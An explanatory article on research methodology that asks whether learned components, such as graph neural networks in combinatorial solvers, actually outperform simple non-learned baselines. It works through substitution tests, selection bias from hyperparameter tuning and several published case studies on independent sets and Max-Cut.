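# Do learned components beat simple non-learned baselines in machine-learning research?

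## What it means for a learned component to add value

Most machine-learning papers compare methods. Typically, a team trains part of a system on data and reports that the system does better than earlier methods, called baselines, on a set of test problems. The trained part is the learned component, for example a neural network that scores moves inside a search. Some baselines involve no learning, such as a greedy rule, a classical solver or a physics simulation. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, many apparent improvements shrink or disappear once the baselines are properly tuned, while others remain. Whether an improvement remains depends a good deal on exactly what the researchers compared.

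### Three questions in one claim

*Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) lists the hypothesis "our method outperforms all baselines" as a pitfall because "better" and "outperforms" are too vague to test. The claim combines at least three questions, and each needs its own experiment.

Someone with a problem to solve wants to know whether the whole system beats the best existing method. Finding out requires comparing it with a properly working version of the strongest available method.

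A learned component adds value only if the system that uses it beats a simple baseline. If a ten-line rule does as well as a network that took four days to train, the network's extra complexity gave no benefit on those test problems, even if the network beats other methods.

The substitution test measures how much a learned component contributes to a system by replacing only that component with random values, an untrained copy or a fixed rule. If the score barely changes, training contributed little. Comparisons with outside methods are little help in isolating this contribution, because a system usually contains much besides its network, such as a search procedure, a hand-written repair step, fast code and a graphics processor (GPU). Using random values as the replacement shows whether training added anything at all, while using a fixed rule shows whether it added anything that a person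 could not have quickly written by hand.

Whether a learned component helps and whether the whole system beats a simple baseline are separate questions. A system can set a record with a useless network because the search around the network produces the good results. A network can also be much better than random values even though the system that contains it loses to a greedy rule.

### A running example: the maximum independent set

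Combinatorial optimisation means finding the best of a finite but enormous number of options, such as the shortest tour through a thousand cities. Another example is the maximum independent set problem, which can be solved by hand in small cases. A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join some pairs of nodes. An independent set is a group of nodes with no edge between any two of them, and the maximum independent set is the largest such group. If the nodes are guests and an edge joins any two who quarrel, it is the largest group that can be invited without a quarrel. No known algorithm finds the maximum quickly on every large graph.

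A graph has six nodes, A to F, and seven edges: A–B, A–C, B–E, C–F, D–E, D–F and E–F. A node's degree is its number of edges, so A, B, C and D have degree 2, and E and F have degree 3. The lowest-degree greedy rule adds a node with the smallest degree to the set, deletes it and its neighbours, and repeats on the remaining graph. Ties go to the earlier letter. The rule takes A and deletes B and C. That leaves D, E and F, all joined to one another, so the rule takes D and deletes E and F. The resulting set is {A, D}.

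The rule favours nodes with few neighbours because choosing one rules out few other candidates. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026), which uses the rule to thin out test questions for language models, states that the resulting set has at least as many nodes as the sum of 1/(degree + 1) over the whole graph. Here that sum is 4 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/4, or about 1.83, so the rule had to return at least two nodes.

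The greedy answer, {A, D}, can be improved by local search, which starts from a complete solution and makes repeated small changes to improve it. For independent sets, the usual change is the (1,2)-swap, which removes one node and adds two. Removing A from {A, D} allows B and C to be added, since their other neighbours, E and F, are not in the set and no edge joins B to C. The new set, {B, C, D}, has three nodes. This is the maximum, because an independent set can contain at most one of D, E and F and at most two of A, B and C. The greedy answer therefore had an optimality gap, the shortfall from the best known solution, of 33 per cent.

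Local search can get stuck. If the rule had taken E instead of D at its second step, no (1,2)-swap could have improved {A, E}. The algorithm of Andrade and colleagues, which *Accelerating Local Search for the Maximum Independent Set Problem* (2016) reviews, escapes by forcing an outside node into the set, removing the neighbours that conflict with it, and resuming the swaps. Here, forcing D in removes E, and A can then be swapped for B and C. KaMIS, the strongest classical solver in the comparison by Wu, Zhao and Arora, *Unrealized Expectations* (2025), alternates greedy steps, local search and reductions, which are rules that shrink the graph before the search continues.

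A graph neural network assigns each node a list of numbers. Each layer recomputes every node's list from its neighbours' lists, using learned weights. After the last layer, the network turns each list into a score, such as the probability that the node belongs to a maximum independent set.

*Graph Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2020), a survey, describes how Li and colleagues use such a network. At each step, their basic method takes the node with the highest probability, deletes it and its neighbours, and runs the network again on the remaining graph. This is the greedy rule with a learned score. Replacing the score with random numbers gives the random greedy algorithm, which *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (2022) calls the simplest possible algorithm for the problem. The substitution test is therefore easy to run here, and *What's Wrong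 with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* (2022) ran it on a tree search, replacing the network's output with random values.

The survey illustrates this with a square of four nodes, which has two maximum independent sets, each a pair of opposite corners. The basic network gives every corner a probability of 0.5, so its scores don't help choose between them. The loop still finds a maximum set, because whichever corner it takes first, the deletion step leaves only the opposite one. Someone who looked only at the final answer would wrongly credit the network with a perfect result.

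### From trivial predictors to fitted models

Some baselines are harder to beat than others. The weakest is the trivial predictor, which always predicts the average or assumes that nothing will change. A system that cannot beat it has found no usable signal. For search problems, the equivalent is random choice. Eimer and colleagues recommend a random baseline in most studies, and suggest giving random search two, four or ten times the computing resources to see whether a more sophisticated method beats simply using more machines.

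A hand-written rule such as lowest-degree greedy is a step higher. It takes little compute, but Wu and colleagues note that most papers on AI methods for independent sets leave it out. Classical solvers like KaMIS, which took years of engineering, are above it. Small fitted models, such as a linear regression or a shallow network, come next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* arranges the baselines for a network-control problem in much this order: shortest-path routing, classical optimisation, simple learning methods, and then the strong learned competitors. A project that built baselines automatically for 36 published studies also scores simple baselines by strength.

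"Simple" and "non-learned" are easy to confuse, but they are different properties. KaMIS involves no learning, yet it is not simple. PCQO, which Wu and colleagues class as a non-learning method, improves a candidate solution step by step on a GPU without training. However, it needs a search over its settings to give good results, and choosing the settings that work best on sample graphs is already a modest form of fitting to data. A multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network that, on graph data, reads each node's own features and ignores the edges. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) collected results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on graph learning. In 57.3 per cent of the papers that report results on the Cornell dataset, the best known perceptron beats every other method in the paper. Because the perceptron is itself trained, this is evidence against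 the value of using the edges on Cornell, not against the value of learning.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Even a well-chosen baseline can lose unfairly if it and the learned method differ in tuning budget, hardware and time, problem instances, or the inputs they receive. These conditions need to match, or the differences at least need to be disclosed.

The tuning budget is the number of settings that researchers try, and the computing time they spend, to get the best out of a method. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), distinguish an algorithm with its settings still open from one with every setting fixed. A claim that one open algorithm beats another needs a search over settings for both, because one bad choice of settings proves little about the others. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026),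 which re-tunes networks that simulate physical systems, argues that a carefully tuned new method should not be compared with a baseline that had little or no tuning. For the same reason, it says its own tuned figures should not serve as targets for later claims. It also asks researchers to treat a run stopped while its error was still falling as a measurement limited by the budget, not as the best the model can do.

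Systems given the same time budget may not run for the same time. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared systems that choose and tune machine-learning models automatically, and gave three of them the same nominal budget. Two treated it as a hard limit. The paper's own system checked it only when deciding whether to start another iteration, so it could overrun. Reporting actual running times alongside the nominal budget is enough to reveal any overrun.

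Classical solvers and neural networks often cannot be compared on the same hardware, because the solvers run on ordinary processors and the networks generally need GPUs. Wu and colleagues gave the classical methods one processor thread, 64 gigabytes of memory and up to 24 hours, and the learned methods at least one high-end GPU and up to 96 hours, including training. There is no neutral way to convert between these resources. But if the learned methods lose despite having more, the imbalance cannot explain the loss, whereas a win would leave open whether the extra resources were responsible. Whether training time should count at all depends on how the model will be used, since it is negligible when spread over a million similar graphs but makes up most of the computing time for a single graph.

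A fair comparison at least runs every method on the same problem instances, none of which were used for tuning. The result can also depend on how closely the test instances resemble the training instances. Wu and colleagues trained each learned method on 4,000 graphs generated with the same parameters as the test graphs or drawn from the same real-world collection. A learned method that wins on such graphs may not win on different ones. The greedy rule needs no training graphs, so a mismatch between training and test graphs can't affect it.

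Methods differ in their inputs in ways that a results table may not show. Among the learned solvers that Wu and colleagues tested, DIFUSCO needs training graphs with solutions already computed by another solver, while three others train on graphs without solutions. The most damaging input is the evaluation data itself, which usually enters when researchers use it to choose settings.

### How selection alone produces a lead

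Suppose two methods are equally good. Each has a true score of 80, and the scores of its settings are normally distributed around 80 with a standard deviation of 1. The researchers try 20 settings of their own method and report the best score, but they run the other method only once, with its default setting. How large a lead should they expect for their method?

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) shows how to calculate the expected best score from n independent tries. The best falls below a given value only if all n tries do, so its probability of doing so is that of a single try raised to the power n. Averaging over the resulting distribution gives the expected best. For normally distributed scores, *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives this as n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx standard deviations above the mean, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the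 probability of falling below x. For n = 20 this comes to about 1.87. If a method with a learned component and a baseline both average 80 with a standard deviation of one point, the expected best of 20 tries with the learned component is about 81.9, which is 1.9 points above the baseline's average even though the two methods do not differ.

The value of the 1.9-point lead depends on why scores vary between settings. If the variation is noise from a small test set or a lucky random start, the winning setting is no better than the rest, and its score will fall back to about 80 on fresh data. If the settings really differ in quality, the tuned method will still score about 81.9 on fresh data, but the other method would have reached the same score with 20 tries of its own. Testing on new data will reveal a lead that comes from noise, but detecting one that comes from extra tuning requires giving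 both methods the same tuning budget.

Matching budgets do not settle everything either, because methods differ in how widely their settings scatter. Let method P average 80 with a standard deviation of 1, and method Q average 79 with a standard deviation of 2:

| Settings tried for each method | Expected best of P | Expected best of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| 4 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| 20 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
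| 100 | 82.5 | 84.0 |

P wins with one try, and Q wins from four tries onwards, so the better choice depends on how many settings a user will try. For this reason, *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) recommends reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of settings tried, instead of a single maximum.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines a real case of this lopsided comparison in language models, where an automatically tuned procedure is compared with an untuned default. It checks whether the reported gap has the right sign.

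*When Layer Selection Misleads Speech Depression Detection*, a 2026 preprint by Pérez-Toro, Gimeno-Gómez and Rückert, measures the effect in systems that detect depression from recorded interviews. These systems take a large network already trained on speech and read off the activity of one of its layers. Researchers usually try every layer and report the best. They measure success by the AUC, the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen depressed speaker above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Maier (2026), a colleague of Pérez-Toro's, gives the figures in *Best of 25 Is Not a Result*.

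Choosing the best of 25 layers on the same data used for the reported score inflated the AUC by 0.05 to 0.09, depending on the network. Nested selection avoids this by choosing the layer on one group of speakers and scoring it on another. It lowered the AUC of the speech network wav2vec2 from 0.65, a useful signal, to 0.56, barely better than chance.

Two controls rule out the objection that the layers might simply be good at predicting depression. In 300 simulations with 25 sets of uninformative random features, best-of-25 selection gave an average AUC of 0.64. With the real network layers and shuffled diagnoses, it gave 0.59. Nested selection gave 0.50 in both controls. The lower figure for real layers is plausible because neighbouring layers are similar, so 25 of them amount to fewer than 25 independent tries. The inflation grew as the data shrank, from 0.08 with 140 participants to 0.14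 with 40.

With the selection done properly, a compact model with 119 input features and about 120 trainable parameters reached 0.75, while the best of the large speech networks reached 0.66. This is a good result for a simple baseline, though it comes from a single collection of interviews. It is not a win for a non-learned method, because some of the features describe emotion in the voice and come from an encoder trained on English speech.

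The order of the five speech networks almost exactly reversed on the official held-out test set, which has 47 speakers. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) did not use that test set for its own reference figure on an extended version of the same interviews. It left out one speaker at a time instead.

Selection on the evaluation data does not always do this much harm. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert deliberately tuned every model on the test data of two image or signal benchmarks and three language tasks. This biased the scores, but the ranking of the models stayed essentially the same, and in many cases the procedure picked the same model as proper tuning would have. They tuned all the models the same way, so most of the bias cancelled. In the worked example, only one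 side had 20 tries, so its bias does not cancel.

It is hard to establish how often papers report weak baseline results, but Ritzert's collection offers an estimate for graph learning. In 67.1 per cent of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a value that another paper had already published for the same method. This figure overstates the neglect of any single baseline, because the collection holds about 31 results per paper and each paper therefore has many chances to contain a weak one. Among individual results, the share peaks at 29.6 per cent, on the Actor dataset. The best published value for a popular method is also the maximum over many teams' attempts, so it is subject to the same selection effect as the best of 20 settings. Still, in 38.5 per cent of cases, substituting the better published value closed at least half the distance between the baseline and the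 best method on record. The problem was less common on the datasets of the Open Graph Benchmark, which maintains a public leaderboard where researchers can look up published values.

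## Two graph search algorithms in which the network could be replaced

Li, Chen and Koltun (2018), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Networks and Guided Tree Search*, built a much stronger solver for independent sets around the greedy loop with a learned score. The network is the only part of the full solver that learns from data. The other parts are a queue of partial solutions, a set of graph reductions and a local search.

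### How the guided tree search works

Li and colleagues avoided the uninformative 0.5 scores of the square example by making the network output 32 sets of node probabilities, called probability maps, instead of one. During training, only the map closest to the known solution counts towards the error, so different maps can represent different solutions. On the square, one map could give high probabilities to one pair of opposite corners, and another map to the other pair.

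The search keeps a queue of partial solutions. In each of these, some nodes are in the set, their neighbours are out, and the rest are undecided. One step of the search goes as follows:

1. Draw a partial solution from the queue at random.
2. Run the network on the undecided nodes to get 32 maps.
3. For each map, go through the nodes from most to least probable. Put each one in the set and its neighbours out, and stop on reaching a node that is already out.
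4. Put the 32 extended solutions back in the queue, except for complete ones, which become candidates for the final answer.

For a graph of 1,000 nodes, this produces up to 20,000 different candidates in ten minutes on a desktop computer, or 100,000 with several threads.

Graph reduction, also called kernelization, shrinks the graph before the network runs, in a way that still allows a maximum independent set of the original graph to be recovered. A node with only one neighbour always belongs to some maximum independent set, so the simplest rule is to add that node to the solution and delete its neighbour. Another rule, folding, applies to a node with exactly two neighbours that share no edge. Some maximum independent set contains either that node or both its neighbours, so the algorithm merges the three into one node and decides later which to include.

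Folding alone is enough for the lowest-degree rule to solve the six-node example from the previous section. The edges are A–B, A–C, B–E, C–F, D–E, D–F and E–F, and without folding the rule found only two nodes, A and D. A can be folded because its two neighbors, B and C, share no edge. Merging A, B and C gives a node X with edges to E and F. The lowest-degree rule now takes X and then D. Unfolding replaces X with B and C, which gives the maximum set, {B, C, D}.

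Finally, the local search tries (1,2)-swaps on every complete candidate. The published code takes both its reductions and its local search from KaMIS, the classical solver.

Li and colleagues trained the network on SATLIB, a collection of logic formulas. Each formula has about 400 clauses of three terms, and solving it means finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. A formula becomes a graph of about 1,200 nodes, one for each term in each clause, with edges between terms of the same clause and between terms that contradict each other. An independent set with as many nodes as there are clauses solves the formula. Training used 38,000 formulas and took about 16 hours. The results on 1,000 test formulas were:

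| Method | Average set size | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 403.98 | 0% |
| Greedy rule with reduction and local search | 424.82 | 7.9% |
| Gurobi, a commercial general-purpose solver | 426.86 | 98.5% |
| ReduMIS, a solver from the KaMIS project | 426.90 | 100% |
| Guided tree search | 426.90 | 100% |

Adding reduction and local search to the greedy rule closed 20.8 nodes of the 22.9-node gap between it and the best result. The remaining 2.1 nodes are the hardest to gain, as the share of solved formulas shows. But the greedy rule made one attempt per graph, while the tree search could keep producing candidates for up to ten minutes. The table doesn't include a tree search with unlearned scores, which would isolate the network's contribution.

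The paper's own breakdown of the system also includes no version without a trained network. On a validation set, the single-threaded solver solved 98.8 per cent of the formulas. That fell to 91.0 per cent without reduction and to 42.4 per cent without local search. The version closest to a test of learning trained the network in the ordinary way, without the 32 specialised maps, and got its variety from random sampling. It solved 59.2 per cent, which suggests that the training mattered to some extent.

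### Random values in place of the network

In *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* (ICLR 2022), Böther, Kißig and colleagues ran the missing experiment. The published code did not run, so they patched it, and they also rewrote the whole search from scratch. They found that one training "epoch" in the published code, normally a full pass over the data, covered only 2,000 of the 38,000 training graphs. They also found that the multi-threaded version used only one of the 32 maps, chosen at random.

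Their rewrite added two ways of handling the queue. One discards the oldest partial solutions when the queue grows too long. The other, weighted selection, favours partial solutions that are closer to completion. These were the results on 500 SATLIB graphs with a limit of 30 seconds per graph:

| Version of the rewritten search | Graphs with any solution | Average set size on those graphs |
|---|---|---|
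| Trained network alone | 2 | 340.50 |
| Plus both queue changes | 211 | 356.93 |
| Plus reduction | 500 | 419.61 |
| Plus local search | 500 | 426.37 |
| Same, with random values for the network | 500 | 426.48 |

The random version, which needs no network computation, did slightly better and found its best solution slightly sooner, after 5.6 seconds on average against 6.2. The two versions were also close on other collections. On 40 graphs designed to be hard, the trained network averaged 44.52 nodes and random values 44.58. On a set of benchmark graphs from the DIMACS challenge, the trained network averaged 76.57 and random values 76.51.

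The non-learned parts therefore accounted for nearly all of the performance. On several families of random graphs, reduction alone reached the optimum, often in a fraction of a second. Böther and colleagues call the search a "smarter brute-force" method, which seems fair for the full version. KaMIS, the source of the reductions and the local search, averaged 426.59 on the same SATLIB graphs and reached its best solution in 4.5 seconds.

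Their stronger claim, that the network learns no meaningful representation of the solution, goes further than their numbers support. In the bare search, with no reduction, local search or queue changes, the trained network beat random values in some cases. On 100 random graphs of 700 to 800 nodes, solutions averaged 37.13 nodes with the network and 33.69 with random values, and both found a solution on every graph. With all the helpers switched on, the averages were 43.91 with the network and 44.02 with random values. The network's scores evidently carried some information about these graphs, but the helpers contributed so much that this information no longer made a difference.

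The gap between the original results and the new runs is far smaller than Böther and colleagues' phrase "not reproducible" suggests. The version that failed on SATLIB had reduction and local search switched off, whereas Li and colleagues got their 426.90 with both switched on. With both on, the original code averaged 426.39 in the new runs, under a much shorter time limit and on a different selection of graphs. Half a node still matters, because one missing node leaves a formula unsolved, and Böther and colleagues do not report the share of formulas solved. The main failure to reproduce was that the trained network did not find good solutions on its own within the time limit.

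Böther and colleagues tried to contact Li and colleagues about the findings, without success. Ahn, Seo and Shin had earlier reported an average of 418 for a modified version of the tree search, but could not supply their modifications. On the 40 hard graphs, the original multi-threaded code, with its trained network, averaged 45.10 nodes against 44.95 for KaMIS. The random values were used only in the rewritten search, so nobody knows whether the original code would have kept this small lead without its network.

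### A solver that did need its network

The same study reached the opposite result for Learning What to Defer (LwD), a solver by Ahn, Seo and Shin. LwD uses reinforcement learning, which trains it on a reward instead of solved examples. Its network labels many nodes in a single step, and the algorithm can undo choices that clash. LwD has no queue, and Böther and colleagues ran it without reduction or local search.

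On SATLIB, LwD averaged 423.48 nodes with its network and 144.85 with random values. On graphs of protein interactions, it averaged 1,001.54 with the network and 251.62 with random values. LwD took under a second on SATLIB, but on the 40 hard graphs it averaged 36.02 nodes, a fifth below KaMIS.

Random values are a very weak baseline for this solver, though. The plain greedy rule in Li and colleagues' table averaged 403.98 nodes on graphs from the same collection. A hand-written rule would therefore achieve roughly 259 of the 279 nodes that LwD gained by using its network instead of random values. The remaining 20 or so are a better estimate of what training added beyond a simple rule. The greedy rule with reduction and local search reached 424.82, slightly more than LwD. The comparison is rough because these numbers come from different test selections and computers.

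Böther and colleagues took the result as a sign that reinforcement learning is better than training on solved examples. The experiment can't support that, because the two solvers differ in much more than how their networks learned. The tree search also used most of KaMIS, while LwD had no other method to rely on when its network's output was replaced with noise. The larger independent-set comparison by Wu and colleagues is better evidence of how learned solvers rank.

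### Tabu search and ECO-DQN

Another graph problem, Max-Cut, is to split the nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. In the six-node example, the best split is {A, E, F} against {B, C, D}, which cuts six of the seven edges. No split can cut all seven, because D, E and F are all connected to one another and two of them must share a group.

Local search for Max-Cut usually moves one node at a time to the other group, a step called a flip. Suppose the search has split the nodes into {A, B, F} and {C, D, E}, which cuts five edges. Flipping A, B or D leaves the total at five, and flipping any other node lowers it. A search that accepts only improvements stops here, one edge short of the maximum.

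Tabu search, which Fred Glover developed, always makes the best available flip, even if that flip gains nothing or loses edges. To avoid undoing its own moves, it bans flipping a node again for a number of steps called the tabu tenure. In the example, suppose ties go to the earlier letter. With no ban, the search would flip A back and forth forever. With a tenure of one step, it flips A, then C, then D, none of which changes the total. Flipping F then gains an edge, and the search reaches the maximum of six.

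The tenure is the only setting in this basic version. If it is too short, the search can cycle among a few solutions, and if it is too long, the ban rules out useful flips. Tabu search involves no learning, but a badly chosen tenure makes it a weak baseline.

*Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced ECO-DQN, which also flips one node at a time and can reverse its choices. A graph neural network estimates the long-run value of flipping each node, and the algorithm flips the node with the highest estimate. The original evaluation ran it from 50 random starting splits per graph and kept the best result. Its developers described it as the new state of the art among reinforcement-learning methods for Max-Cut and reported that it generalized well to graphs of unseen sizes and structures.

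ECO-DQN's network receives seven hand-designed features for every node. Two of them, the change in the cut if the node flips now and the number of steps since it last flipped, are the two quantities that tabu search uses. Nath and Kuhnle (2023) noticed in *Unveiling the Limits of Learned Local Search Heuristics* that the original evaluation had compared ECO-DQN with strong specialised heuristics but never with plain tabu search. The evaluation therefore could not show whether the network improved on tabu search or performed well only because it used the same two quantities.

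### SoftTabu

Nath and Kuhnle built a simplified version of ECO-DQN, called SoftTabu, by replacing the graph network with a linear regression and keeping only the two tabu-related features. The training method and reward stayed much the same. SoftTabu scores each flip as a weighted sum of its immediate gain and the time since the node last flipped. It is a simple baseline but still a learned one, because it learns its weights from data.

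On synthetic graphs with up to 200 nodes, nearly every method came within a fraction of a per cent of the best known cut. The exceptions were the older learned solver S2V-DQN and a basic greedy search. Tabu search, ECO-DQN and SoftTabu were practically tied, so tests on graphs this small could not show which was best.

Harder graphs did separate them. The Gset collection is a standard test for Max-Cut heuristics. Nath and Kuhnle trained both learned methods on random graphs of 200 nodes, then ran them on Gset with five starts per graph. This table gives the average cut as a percentage of the best known one:

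| Graph type | Nodes | Tabu search | ECO-DQN | SoftTabu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 800 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 98.4 |
| Toroidal grid | 800 | 95.1 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Skewed | 800 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 97.3 |
| Random | 2,000 | 95.3 | 98.1 | 97.7 |
| Toroidal grid | 2,000 | 91.5 | 96.9 | 98.3 |
| Skewed | 2,000 | 94.9 | 86.4 | 96.5 |

ECO-DQN led only on random graphs, the type it had trained on, and there by about half a percentage point. On the large skewed graphs it fell ten points behind SoftTabu. The network and the five extra features therefore helped slightly on familiar graphs and hurt much more on unfamiliar ones, which is nearly the opposite of the generalisation originally claimed for ECO-DQN. Nath and Kuhnle reproduced ECO-DQN's published performance on the synthetic graphs, so a faulty copy of the method does not explain this.

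The two methods also found different strategies. Nath and Kuhnle measured how often each one picked the flip with the best immediate gain, and the rates differed greatly. Removing a component can therefore change how a system reaches its score without changing the score.

SoftTabu also beat plain tabu search on five of the six groups. By itself, the table is evidence that learning two weights was worthwhile but learning a whole graph network was not.

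### Tabu search against a wider field

*A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (2024) then tested a larger group of learned methods in a common framework, MaxCut-Bench. The software supports ECO-DQN, S2V-DQN and six other learned heuristics, and its test graphs include instances long used for classical solvers. Tabu search beat all but one of the learned heuristics in the evaluation on cut quality, scaling to larger graphs and generalisation. The benchmark's developers recommend tabu search as a baseline for any future Max-Cut heuristic. They also confirmed that a linear model with a few tabu-related features matches ECO-DQN.

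Tabu search did better here than in 2023. The tenure may be part of the reason, since the method's performance can depend heavily on this one number, and the two studies may not have set it equally well.

The exception was ANYCSP, which *One Model, Any CSP* (2022) presents as a general learned search for constraint satisfaction problems, where a solver assigns values to variables subject to rules. Max-Cut fits this format, with one variable per node and one rule per edge. ANYCSP's graph network updates the whole assignment in one step, so it can change many nodes at once, whereas tabu search and ECO-DQN change one. This difference probably matters because a simple rule like choosing the node with the best gain, excluding banned nodes, doesn't translate directly to changing many nodes, so a network may have more to learn.

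ANYCSP's win over plain tabu search is a real achievement, but in newer measurements other methods did better on Max-Cut. *Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles* (Soleymani, Karalias and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 35 Gset graphs by their average gap to published reference cuts. ANYCSP's gap was 0.95 per cent, and it took 171 seconds per graph on average. The paper's own learned method had a gap of 0.87 per cent in 0.2 seconds, and breakout local search, a classical method specialised for Max-Cut, had a gap of 0.22 per cent in one second.

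ECO-DQN's gap in the same test was 11.89 per cent, worse than the 3.48 per cent of a simple greedy method. That figure may understate how well ECO-DQN performs when it is run well. Its gap on the 800-node graphs was 9.86 per cent, whereas Nath and Kuhnle measured gaps of 1 to 6 per cent on their three 800-node groups, with twice as many steps per start. The training graphs, the number of starts and the selection of test graphs also differed.

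### A substitution test that learning passed

Soleymani and colleagues also tested replacing the network in their own system, on a task called densest k-subgraph. The task is to choose k nodes, here 100, with as many edges as possible among them. The maximum for 100 nodes is 4,950 edges.

Their method samples m nodes from those that look well connected. For each sampled node, it computes ten hand-designed features of every node in the graph, such as its degree and how much its neighbourhood overlaps with the sampled node's. A small neural network turns these features into a correction, which the method adds to two fixed scoring terms. The 100 highest-scoring nodes form one candidate, and the method returns the best of the m candidates. They trained the network on synthetic graphs of 500 nodes and tested it on 12 real networks with up to 4.8 million nodes.

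The substitution test compared the trained network with its saved starting state, using the same features, fixed terms and sampled nodes for both. With m = 200 candidates, the average number of edges rose from 2,324.83 untrained to 3,043.86 trained, a gain of 31 per cent. With m = 1,000, it rose from 2,484.22 to 3,127.00, or 26 per cent. Searching more candidates did not make up for the lack of training, since the untrained network with 1,000 candidates still averaged far fewer edges than the trained one with 200.

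The untrained network's correction starts at exactly zero, so the untrained version is a hand-written rule made of the two fixed terms. This makes it a harder test than random values would be, and a more informative one than the LwD test. The 31 per cent therefore measures the value of training on top of the hand-designed parts, not how much those parts contribute. On two of the 12 networks, the hand-written rule already reached the ceiling of 4,950 edges, so training could not improve the result.

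Although the average does not show it, training helped on only nine of the 12 networks, made no difference on two and hurt on one, a map of California's roads. There, training reduced the result from 114 edges to 45, while L-ADMM, a classical optimisation method, found 181. The training graphs contained tightly connected groups of nodes, which road networks mostly lack, so the neural network had probably learned a preference that does not suit them.

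Over the 12 networks, with m = 200, the trained system averaged slightly more edges than FW-DL, the best of the three classical methods in the comparison, in less than a tenth of the time. Without training, it would have averaged about as many edges as the weakest of the three. FW-DL found more edges on several individual networks, and its largest lead was on com-Youtube, with 2,659 edges against 2,117.

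The result of a substitution test can change with the component, the system, the replacement or the set of problems. The network of Li and colleagues added nothing when used with KaMIS's reductions and local search, but it did help on random graphs without them. A different network might still help in the same place in the full system. In MaxCut-Bench, for example, some combinations of deep learning and local search improved on the local search alone. The same caution applies to the learned heat maps that guide searches for short travelling-salesman tours.

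The choice of replacement needs the most thought. Replacing the network with random values removes everything it contributed, including any hand-designed features that reached the search through it. An untrained copy can still pass those features to the search, so it may perform well without having learned anything, and a small gap between it and the trained version could mean only that the features were good. SoftTabu, a third replacement, is a smaller model that still learns. Comparing it with ECO-DQN could show that ECO-DQN's graph network was unnecessary, but only a comparison with plain tabu search could test whether any learning was needed.

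## Neural solvers for independent sets against a greedy rule and a classical solver

The tree search of Li and colleagues included reductions and a local search that could work well without its network. Many other neural solvers for independent sets lack these components and rely on the network for almost the whole answer. Replacing such a network with random values makes a very weak comparison, as the test of LwD showed. The lowest-degree greedy rule, which takes very little compute, and KaMIS, the strongest classical solver, are more informative comparisons.

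### A network trained on a single graph

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, proposed a solver that needs no training set. They start by writing the problem as an energy, which is a cost that is lowest for the best solution. Node i has a variable x_i, equal to 1 if the node is in the set and 0 if it is not. The cost is

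−Σ x_i + P Σ x_i x_j

where the first sum runs over the nodes and the second over the edges. Every chosen node lowers the cost by 1, and every edge with both ends chosen raises it by a penalty P, which they set to 2. In the six-node graph with edges A–B, A–C, B–E, C–F, D–E, D–F and E–F, the set {B, C, D} costs −3. Adding E would gain 1 but break the rule on two edges, B–E and D–E, so the cost would rise to 0.

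Neural networks train by small adjustments, which require a cost that changes gradually, but this cost is defined only for zeros and ones. Schuetz and colleagues therefore replace each x_i with a probability between 0 and 1. If all six nodes have probability 0.5, for example, the relaxed cost is −3 + 2 × 7 × 0.25 = 0.5. A two-layer graph network takes random numbers at each node as input and outputs the probabilities. Training then adjusts its weights, for up to about 100,000 steps, to lower the relaxed cost on this one graph. Finally, the method rounds every probability to 0 or 1 and, wherever both ends of an edge are in the set, removes one of them.

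The method trains a new network from scratch for each graph. This training is itself the search for a solution, so Wu and colleagues describe the method as optimisation without machine learning.

The tests used random d-regular graphs, in which every node has d neighbours and the edges are otherwise random. On graphs of 10,000 to a million nodes, the method found independent sets containing 41.6 per cent of the nodes for d = 3 and 33.8 per cent for d = 5. The proven upper bounds are 45.5 and 38.4 per cent, so the approximation ratios (the size found divided by the bound) were about 0.92 and 0.88. According to the paper's abstract, the method "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers" and scales to millions of variables.

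For independent sets, Schuetz and colleagues compared their network with only one existing solver, the Boppana–Halldórsson algorithm from a general Python library. The algorithm's running time grew as n^2.9, and they ran it only on graphs of up to a few hundred nodes. On the large graphs, where they claim the network's main advantage, they compared it only with theoretical bounds.

### The greedy rule on the same kind of graph

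In response, the physicists Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi wrote the comment *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*. They ran the lowest-degree greedy rule on random regular graphs with d = 3 and d = 5. All nodes start with the same degree, so the first choice is arbitrary. Deleting the chosen node and its neighbours lowers the degrees of nearby nodes, so the rule can choose by degree from the second step.

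At d = 5, the greedy sets were 6 per cent larger than the network's. At a million nodes, the greedy rule on a laptop took less than 1/10,000 of the network's published running time. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi also listed the ratios of stronger non-learned methods, including simulated annealing, a local search that sometimes accepts a worse solution, but less often as it proceeds.

| Method | Ratio at d = 3 | Ratio at d = 5 |
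|---|---|---|
| Network, as first published | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Lowest-degree greedy rule | about 0.95 | about 0.93 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| Estimated true maximum | 0.990 | 0.987 |

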